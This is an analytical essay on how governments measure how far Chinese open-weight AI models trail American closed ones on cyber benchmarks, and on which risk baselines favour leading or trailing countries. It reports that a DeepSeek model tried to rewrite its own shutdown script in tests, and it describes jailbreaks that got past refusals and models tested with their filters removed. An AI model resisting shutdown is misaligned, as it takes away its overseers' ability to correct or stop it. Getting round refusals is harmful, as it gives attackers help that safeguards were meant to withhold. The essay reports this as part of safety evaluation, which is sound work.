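*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to a rival. Participants recruited online played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round onwards, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, while a single round paid at most 2.4.

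Players who had made unsafe choices and then won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds faced a 45% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. With both players' previous moves and positions taken into account, the odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

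The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the most detailed model, after a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left each player's first move out of the model. After a player's own unsafe choice, the model instead estimates that players who were ahead were more likely than those behind to choose unsafe again.

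The rules of the game may also have encouraged trailing players to take risks. Only winners and players who tied could suffer the setback, so someone who expected to lose risked little by choosing unsafe. A country that trails in AI, however, could cause a catastrophe without catching up, and other countries would suffer too. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their game leaves out such shared harm. They also had no group that played without a rival, so they could not measure how much risk people would have taken without competition.

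The imitation result is more useful for judging the claim that rivals will build regardless. It is a correlation from an unplanned analysis, but it suggests that players took their opponents' behaviour into account. If two players copy each other and both start with the same choice, safe or unsafe, they will keep making it. Of the four simple strategies the researchers compared in the 90% group, only starting safe and then copying the opponent was stable when everyone used it. Many players in that group still chose unsafe.

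Unlike governments, each of those players could see the opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk on a screen. A country that announces a pause can keep training its next model in private, and a rival willing to copy the pause may never learn whether it was real.

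## Which baselines do governments use, and how far do their findings differ?

American and British government institutes regularly test the models that rivals release. They often report the result as a capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and that of a later model that matches it on a given test. Their baseline is usually the best closed models, most of them American. The EU's rules set other baselines, and some Chinese assessments compare models with a fixed level of danger instead of with each other.

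### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. Its first such evaluation, which NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates.

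That baseline suits the question of who is ahead, but it is less useful for estimating how much danger DeepSeek's models add, which depends on what attackers could already use. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That gap should matter to a company choosing a model for customer service, but it matters much less to an attacker who can download an open model and remove its refusals.

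CAISI's later reports contain some of the data for an open-weight baseline, although their main finding is usually a gap with American models. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lagged behind the leading American models. It outscored the other open models in the comparison on one cyber test but not on another. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, it scored 50.5%, which was 16 points below Anthropic's closed Opus 4 but 8 points above OpenAI's gpt-oss, the next-best open model. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, nearly 10 points below gpt-oss.

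### British tests of open models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open-weight models with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, treats the lag between them as roughly the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare before anyone may be able to get similar abilities without the safeguards.

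The institute used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each covering a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. They range from novice level to problems for people with more than ten years' experience. The second is a set of simulated company networks, in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

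On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 did as well as a model almost seven months older. The institute concluded that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

DeepSeek's model falls outside that range on the simulated network. It did worse there than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on that test must be more than seven months.

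### Eight lags for two models

CAISI tested the same two models. The table puts its results beside the British ones and adds the lag implied by DeepSeek's own figures.

| Model and test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, developer's own figures | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK simulated network | None given; below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
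| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, UK narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, UK simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |

The two governments agree closely about GLM-5.2 when they measure similar things. Both found that it was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. CAISI's six-month figure is longer because it also covers software engineering, science and mathematics.

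CAISI (2026) reported only an overall lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the individual scores show that the lag depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The model scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6, which was about two months older, on four of the nine benchmarks, all four in science or mathematics. It scored 14 points lower on hacking challenges, 16 lower on rewriting programs in another language and 17 lower on abstract puzzles. An assessor who used only the mathematics tests would have found no lag behind Opus 4.6. Those tests may also be too easy to separate the models, since every model scored at least 90%.

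CAISI combines the scores with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that:

chance that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the models' results. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, so the single set of abstract puzzles counted as much as all the mathematics tests together.

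CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two months later, does not include those puzzles among its benchmarks. It gives scores for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model on eight benchmarks, and the two are within about two points of each other on seven. Yet CAISI had matched DeepSeek's model to GPT-5, from August 2025, and matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking challenges, which may explain part of that four-month difference. The change in the tests probably explains some of the rest.

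The measured lag also depends on which earlier model assessors choose as the match. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads the British chart as placing DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Counting from Opus 4.5 gives the institute's figure of five months, while counting from GPT-5, which DeepSeek's model had fully matched, gives eight months, the same as CAISI's overall figure.

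Both governments measured these lags against leading closed models, so the type of baseline does not explain the difference between five months and eight. The whole difference could come from which tasks and which closed model each government chose for the comparison.

### Benchmarks that outsiders cannot check

DeepSeek's own figures imply a much shorter lag than CAISI's, and part of CAISI's evidence comes from tests the public cannot see. One is PortBench, CAISI's own program-rewriting test. The abstract puzzles come from a "semi-private" set that a few outside organisations may have seen.

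Because the tasks are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are fair, whether the answers are right or whether the tasks resemble anything an attacker would do. This matters more when the tester belongs to a government that wants its own companies to win. The tasks also may not have been secret from every developer, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services. If anyone at those services kept the questions, later American models could benefit, though there is no evidence that this happened.

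Hidden tests are useful because public questions can end up in training data, so a model may score well because it has seen the answers. Developers also choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results, which limited its ability to pick convenient ones. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

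Hidden tests cannot explain the whole disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's hacking challenges are public, and the model trailed Opus 4.6 by almost as much on them as on the two hidden tests. DeepSeek's own report included none of the three. The lower scores could mean that DeepSeek had prepared the model for the tests in its report, or simply that the model is weaker at these kinds of task. CAISI could help outsiders decide between these explanations by publishing PortBench tasks once it stops using them.

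### Testing with the filters off

The American capability scores involve another choice of baseline. For the main comparisons in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of the leading American models without the system-level safeguards that filter requests and answers. The public can use those models only with the filters on. CAISI left the trained refusals in place for every model, including the Chinese ones.

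This matters most for attacks. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. Without filters, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If the filters stopped 44% of an attacker's attempts and the attacker could not get around them, Opus 4.8's effective score would fall to about 21%, roughly equal to GLM-5.2's. If the filters stopped more attempts than that, the attacker would do better with GLM-5.2, although it is months behind.

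Testing without filters is still the right choice for some threats. A spy who steals a model's weights can run the model without the filters, and filters on public requests may not restrain a model that has escaped its developer's control. The unfiltered score is also the best indication of what open models may be able to do once they catch up.

For its safeguard tests, CAISI switched to comparing the American models with their public filters on against the Chinese models as anyone could run them after downloading. This comparison is closer to an attacker's real choice, but the tests measured whether a model would help, not how useful its help would be. On ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI did not test versions of any model without trained refusals, so its results probably understate what a skilled attacker could get from an open model.

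### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, before the company had published its weights. They again used the American models without their filters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives more exact ExploitBench scores.

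| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The type of baseline makes a large difference here. Kimi K3 scored about 8 points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model, and got six steps further on the network. But it scored 44 points lower than the leading American models and finished more than 11 steps behind them. The institutes reported both comparisons but began with the one to the American models. A government worried about what attackers can now download would have put the advance over GLM-5.2 first.

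The choice of American models also affects the comparison. Two weeks earlier, the highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report was 57.2%, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's score is 56% of that but 42% of the average in the joint assessment. The joint assessment must have used stronger models, a different set-up or both. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports, so the set-up or chance probably had some effect.

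Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The network had no active defenders, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the result does not show how reliably the model could attack real companies.

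The institutes called their assessment preliminary and did not give the lag in months. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates used more tasks. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 might be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking help. This weakness is not general to Chinese models, since GLM-5.2 was closer to the American leaders in hacking than it was overall.

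### What the American review leaves out

The US government also reviews new American models before release, but with a different scope. In August 2026, the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for these reviews. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and excludes open models. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished.

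Officials could therefore test a closed American model before release but not an equally capable open one. This difference is hard to justify by the risk of misuse, since a developer cannot recall an open model. The exemption makes more sense if officials expect open models to keep trailing closed ones, because they would then see each dangerous ability first in a closed model, much as NTIA hoped in 2024. But an open model could take the lead in one dangerous skill and might be released before any review.

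"State of the art" is a rolling baseline because a model can fall out of scope when a better one appears. Axios' sources said the framework did not clearly define the term. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering whether to include open models.

Critics have also pointed out that the review misses Chinese models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that it seemed to exclude the open releases that worried Washington most. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) replied that a voluntary framework was never the right tool for those. By November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had found that such models were already widely used across the American economy, so an American estimate that left them out of its baseline would be inaccurate.

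### Reference models in European rules

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the most demanding parts of the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lets a developer skip some work, including independent outside testing, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about it, which is easiest when the developer built it, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways to cause a catastrophe, score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, or have any known differences that would increase the risk.

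This comparison is stricter than a typical marginal-risk rule because the new model is not supposed to add any risk. It also limits baseline drift, because a model that passed only by comparison has not gone through the full assessment and so should not become the reference for the next one. American rules do allow this for medical devices. The weakness is that any model on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, as long as nobody has a good reason to doubt it.

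For security, the Code uses an open-weight baseline. Developers normally have to protect a model's weights from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. As open models improve, the rule will exempt more closed models.

Which of two models is inferior sometimes depends on the task. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro at hacking challenges but scored slightly lower at rewriting programs. A closed model could trail the best open models on average but still be the most useful one for a biological attack. A developer that compared only the averages could leave that model's weights poorly protected.

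### Red lines and comparisons in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, have written a framework that relies on fixed limits. A red line marks a level of danger that no model should cross, and a yellow line gives early warning. The laboratory applied the framework to leading models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none had for cyberattacks. The researchers could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

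These results do not depend on which other models exist, so a model cannot look safer just because a more dangerous one came out first. But they are coarse, so a model could become much more capable without leaving the yellow zone, and a reader would not know how much risk the model had added.

Concordia AI also publishes monitoring reports that score models from several countries on dangerous abilities and on safety. When safety is counted, a weaker model with poor safeguards can rank as more dangerous than a stronger one with good safeguards. CAISI's capability tests, with the filters off, would rank the stronger model as more dangerous.

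DeepSeek has combined the framework's red lines with comparisons. In a policy published in December 2026, it sorts each new model into one of three levels, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe the rules:

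| Level | Comparison | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Extra analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a safe distance from the red lines |

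Both comparisons use rolling baselines, so a later model could be placed in L1 even if it is as capable and dangerous as one placed in L3 this year. The red lines are supposed to identify such models, but L1 models do not need the additional red-line analysis. If several companies followed the same policy, each L2 or L3 release would make it easier for later models to qualify as L1. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models, so outsiders may not be able to tell how large the safety margin is.

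The policy does require tests without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service. In a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. An assessor who tested only the company's online service would have missed most of this behaviour. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

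China's official framework is less specific about comparisons. A national standards committee led work on the first version in 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new law. The second version, from 2025, pairs particular risks with technical countermeasures and calls for a system of safety assessments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the science of measuring such risks is still immature, in China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's three levels are a company's rules, so they do not show which baseline the Chinese government would choose.

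### From a lag to a risk

Each lag measured by CAISI or the British institute is the age of a closed model when an open one matched it. These lags are not estimates of catastrophe risk, because they do not measure how dangerous either model is or how far the best closed models have since moved ahead.

CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrate the second problem. On its scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 199 points below Opus 4.6 and 460 points below GPT-5.5, which came out about two months after Opus 4.6. On a task that Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of solving, DeepSeek's model would have about a 24% chance and GPT-5.5 about 82%. An eight-month lag therefore means a much larger gap in ability when the leaders are improving quickly.

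The British institute warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A lag of four months in June means that an open model had caught up with the leading models of February, but open models could take longer than four months to catch up with those of April.

Cost can matter as much as ability, because a cheaper model lets attackers make more attempts. On narrow hacking tasks that both models always solved, the institute estimated a cost of $0.28 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5, so the same budget would pay for about 45 times as many tasks with DeepSeek's model. CAISI found a much smaller price gap because it used GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar overall ability, as its baseline. Depending on the benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive.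 An attacker who can already use GPT-5.4 mini for the same purpose gains much less from DeepSeek's low price than the comparison with Opus 4.5 suggests.

To turn any of these results into a risk estimate, a government would need the rest of a risk model, including how quickly defenders could respond. For example, an open model might match a closed model's dangerous ability five months after the closed model first shows it. If defenders start work when the closed model first shows the ability, a hospital that needs three months to fix its systems will be ready in time, but one that needs a year will be exposed for seven months.

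## Do marginal-risk measures favour the country that leads?

A country that trails in AI might suspect that marginal-risk measures favour the leader. The leader has already built the most capable systems, and a baseline that includes them treats the danger they added as normal. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Roytburg read this as criticism of American controls on chip exports, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones, but the same suspicion could apply to baselines.

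Marginal-risk measures favour the leading country under some baselines but not others. Safeguards also affect the result, and in some cases they matter more than which country is ahead.

### What a fixed baseline excuses

In the earlier two-country example, the yearly risk was 0.10% with neither country's system and 0.55% with both. If governments fixed the baseline at 0.55%, assessors would attribute none of the rise of 0.45 percentage points to either country. The leader would benefit more, because its attributed risk would otherwise be 0.10 points higher than the follower's, whether assessors counted each country first, counted each last or used the Shapley value.

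The leader gains more if each country has its own baseline. Suppose the follower improves its system until it can do everything the leader's can, as well as everything it could do before. If attackers could already use both countries' systems, this adds nothing to the risk of misuse, so the follower's marginal risk against a common baseline is zero. But the risk from the follower's system alone would rise from 0.40% to 0.55%. A rule that held each country to its own earlier level would therefore count 0.15 percentage points against the follower for catching up, and nothing against the leader for keeping what it had. Naval ratios between the world wars had a similar effect on countries with smaller fleets.

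### Whose models and whose tests

The leading country also supplies many of the models and tests that assessors use. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they could compare it with unfiltered versions of the American models. Chinese institutes are unlikely to get the same access.

A Chinese assessor who wants to use American models as a baseline may have to rely on American figures, because access to those models can be cut off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, two of the leading American models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Access returned on 1 July. By contrast, anyone can download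 and test an open Chinese model, and AISI planned to test Kimi K3 more fully once its weights came out.

Some Chinese analysts distrust such figures. *GT investigates* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences as saying that running "security tests" on Chinese open models and then publishing risk reports is a typical way to scare companies off using them. The team was complaining about American think tanks, universities and security firms, not CAISI. The article also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who recommended that American agencies create regulatory uncertainty around Chinese open models. Ball's advice makes the suspicion more reasonable, but it doesn't show that any particular test was wrong.

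Even a biased test might not help the leader. If a test exaggerates what American models can do, it raises the baseline set by rival models, and a Chinese model then seems to add less risk. The finding that Kimi K3 is far behind the leading American models may be bad publicity for its developer, but it is also evidence that the model gives attackers few abilities that no other system has. Exaggerating the strength of American safeguards would have the opposite effect, because the baseline would look safer than it is and an unguarded Chinese model would seem to add more risk.

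### Who pays under a rolling baseline

Suppose the leader in the two-country example releases a new model that raises the yearly risk from 0.55% to 0.70%. The follower later releases an equally dangerous model, and the risk rises to 0.71%. Assessors using a rolling baseline attribute 0.15 percentage points to the leader and 0.01 to the follower. If the follower had released its model first, these figures would be reversed.

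Other methods divide the same 0.16-point rise very differently. The table assumes that either new model alone would have raised the risk to 0.70%.

| Method | Leader | Follower | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling baseline, leader first | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Baseline fixed just before both releases | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Counting each last | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

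A rolling baseline is bad for a country that keeps moving first. A limit of 0.10 points per release would block the leader's new model, which would add 0.15 points. It would also stop the follower from overtaking, because the follower's model would then be the first of its kind and would add the same amount. But the follower could still catch up with the leader's older system, so the leader would lose its lead. Either country could avoid the limit by reaching the new level in several small steps.

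The marginal risk attributed to the leader also depends on whether the baseline includes the leader's own older system. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted in 2024 that this was unclear for companies. If the baseline included only the follower's older system, the baseline risk would be 0.40%, and the leader's two systems together would add 0.30 percentage points. Including the leader's older system in the baseline would halve the risk attributed to the leader, to 0.15 points.

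Chinese developers have reason to expect to stay behind American ones for some time. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind. Tests of particular skills suggest a gap of months. In either case, a rolling baseline would attribute most of the marginal risk to American developers for as long as they stayed ahead. Such a baseline would serve Beijing's interests, but this is an inference, and Cheung and Wang do not report that Chinese officials have asked for one.

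Being second also gives a country time to learn from the leader's accidents. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that several Chinese experts said Americans would probably be the first to encounter any unexpected danger from AI. Webster suggests that Chinese officials may therefore think they have time to block open releases if necessary.

### When catching up is the danger

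The 0.01 points attributed to the follower cover risks such as terrorism and accidents, and the figure would be much larger if assessors also counted an authoritarian lead in AI as a catastrophe. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic on open-weight models, Amodei called such a lead the main worry and considered it irrelevant whether the models are open. The statement also quotes the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that other powers' progress in AI was challenging US "national security advantages".

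An American assessor who shared this worry might attribute most of the danger to the follower's new model, even if it gave terrorists no new capabilities. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports a similar worry among Chinese officials, who privately fear an American model that they cannot get and that could become an offensive cyber weapon. Safeguards against public misuse would not reassure them, because they fear its use by the American state. For this kind of risk, each country would probably attribute most of the danger to the other, whichever baseline it used.

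### Open weights and safeguards

The comparison so far has been between two countries whose systems have similar safeguards. Now suppose that the leader has a closed model with strong safeguards, and the follower has published an open-weight model that anyone can run without safeguards. Suppose also that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.10% with neither model, 0.20% with only the leader's, 0.50% with only the follower's and 0.52% with both.

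If assessors count each country last, they would attribute 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02 points of risk to the leader and 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32 to the follower. Counting each first gives 0.10 and 0.40, and the Shapley values are 0.06 and 0.36. The follower's share is sixteen times the leader's when each is counted last, four times when each is counted first, and six times with Shapley values. Assessors would therefore attribute the least risk to a leader with a well-guarded model if they used a rival baseline, which counts the leader last.

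The leader's low marginal risk depends on its safeguards working. Suppose that without them the risk would be 0.60% with only the leader's model and 0.62% with both. The marginal risk would be 0.12 percentage points for the leader and 0.02 for the follower. But the leader's average marginal risk would exceed the follower's only if the safeguards were useless more than three-quarters of the time, so occasional failures would not change the ranking.

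The follower's release also makes the leader's safeguards less valuable. They prevent 0.40 points of risk when the leader's model is the only one, but 0.10 once the follower's open model is available.

In his July statement, Amodei argues that open models may be riskier than closed ones, partly because they are hard to guard. Anthropic sells closed models, so this argument suits its business. But he opposes a ban on open models and proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country.

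### Why the follower would want another baseline

A follower that publishes weights would be assigned less marginal risk if assessors compared its new model with existing open models. Suppose the follower had already published an older model, which would produce a risk of 0.45% alone and 0.47% together with the leader's model. The new release would then add 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.32. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. For China, an open-weight baseline would therefore mostly leave out risk from its own companies' earlier releases, just as a fixed baseline would leave out much of the risk the leader had already added.

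The follower could also compare its model with what the leader's model can do, ignoring the leader's safeguards. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) made a similar argument, telling Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little. Most people, the engineer said, lack the computing power to threaten China's security with these models, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models.

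This is a reasonable argument about the American state. It is weaker for a criminal group that can rent computers but cannot get an American model without filters. Webster asks whether any such group has the skill, resources and motive to attack China but is held back by the quality of existing open models, and nobody seems to know. If such a group exists, a better open model adds risk even though a stronger closed one exists.

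The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, also compares open models with closed ones. It recommends the most scrutiny for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. As long as American closed models stay well ahead, Chinese open models would mostly get the lighter measures. But the framework recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one. That recommendation could delay Z.ai's own releases, so self-interest does not explain it.

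Supporters of open models also argue that a figure of 0.32 points would leave out their use in defence. Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked staff trying to defend the company against an attack, so they used an open Chinese model instead. If this happens often, assessors should subtract the attacks that open models help to stop, but one incident can't show how many to subtract.

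### Who gains from each baseline

The next table brings the examples together. The fixed baseline dates from just before the newest releases, and the rolling baseline assumes the leader released first. In the third column, the leader's model is closed and guarded, and the follower's models are open.

| Baseline | Charged most, similar safeguards | Charged most, follower's weights open | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
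| No AI | Leader, 0.40 to 0.30 | Follower, 0.40 to 0.10 | All of each country's past additions count |
| Fixed at a recent date | Neither, 0.15 each | Follower, 0.05 to 0 | Older systems are free, and only new releases count |
| Rolling | Leader, 0.15 to 0.01 | Follower, 0.32 to 0.10 | The first to add a danger is charged for it, but an unguarded model can add more later |
| Best open-weight model | Leader | Follower, 0.05 to 0.02 | Earlier open releases are free, and the leader's models go furthest beyond them |
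| Rival's best system | Leader, 0.15 to 0.05 | Follower, 0.32 to 0.02 | Dangers that both countries' systems create are left out |

When the two countries have similar safeguards, at least as much risk is attributed to the leader as to the follower in every row of the table. Marginal-risk measures therefore do not generally favour the leader. Fixed baselines do, to the extent that they leave out more of the leader's past contribution to risk, and this is especially true of limits based on each country's own earlier level.

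The leader does better in the third column because its model is guarded, and a follower with a guarded model could gain in the same way. Alibaba offered its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service, although Webster reports that the company went back to publishing its top models' weights with Qwen 3.8. A leading country whose companies published their best models' weights would lose the advantage.

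If the numbers were roughly like these, a leading country with guarded models would want to be measured against its rival's best system. A follower with open models would choose the best existing open model as its baseline, or a comparison of capabilities that ignored safeguards. This is an inference from each country's interests, but people on both sides already use the other's systems to justify their own. The Zhipu engineer pointed to stronger American models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", although the essay also calls for slower progress.

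### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company capable of building a leading model, but attackers could use other countries' models against them, and an escaped system could harm them too. In the continued example, the yearly risk ends at 0.71%, which is 0.61 percentage points higher than in a world without AI but only 0.16 points above a baseline fixed at 0.55%. These countries have no past contributions to the risk to excuse, so they have reason to prefer the no-AI baseline, especially if they want help paying for defences. This too is an inference from their interests.

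The same model may also add more risk in some countries than in others. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that whether a model's risk is acceptable depends partly on how well the society receiving it can withstand and recover from harm. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to organisations it trusted so that they could strengthen their defences. A hospital elsewhere that depends on different software may get no such head start. An American estimate of the risk an open model adds could therefore be too low for a country with weaker defences.

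But these countries also need the models. Just Security argues that most governments will never be able to build frontier models and will instead adapt open ones to local languages and laws. Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), President Xi said there that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

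If regulators used a no-AI baseline to approve releases, these countries could lose access to open models. In the safeguards example, the risk attributed to the new open model would be 0.40 points under that baseline, compared with 0.05 if the baseline were the older open model. Roytburg also notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the safety rules that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed to the Security Council. A government that relies on open models might therefore want to measure total risk against the no-AI baseline but use a more permissive baseline to decide which models to allow.

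It would also have trouble making the estimate. With enough computing power, its experts could download a Chinese open model, remove the refusals and test it. For an American closed model, they would need the developer's cooperation to do the same, and a US export order could cut off even ordinary access. Their estimate would probably be more reliable for the follower's share of the risk than for the leader's.

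## Have states agreed on reference baselines before?

Governments have agreed on baselines for warships, greenhouse gases, self-driving cars and genetically modified food, even though each government would have gained from a different one. Some were quantities at a particular date, such as the size of a navy in 1921. Others were familiar things to compare a new product with, such as a careful driver or an ordinary soybean.

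### Warships and existing strength

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that they could barely afford. At the Washington Naval Conference, which opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap 66 that they had already built or begun. Hughes took each navy's existing strength as the baseline for its future size. By American calculations, this gave a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

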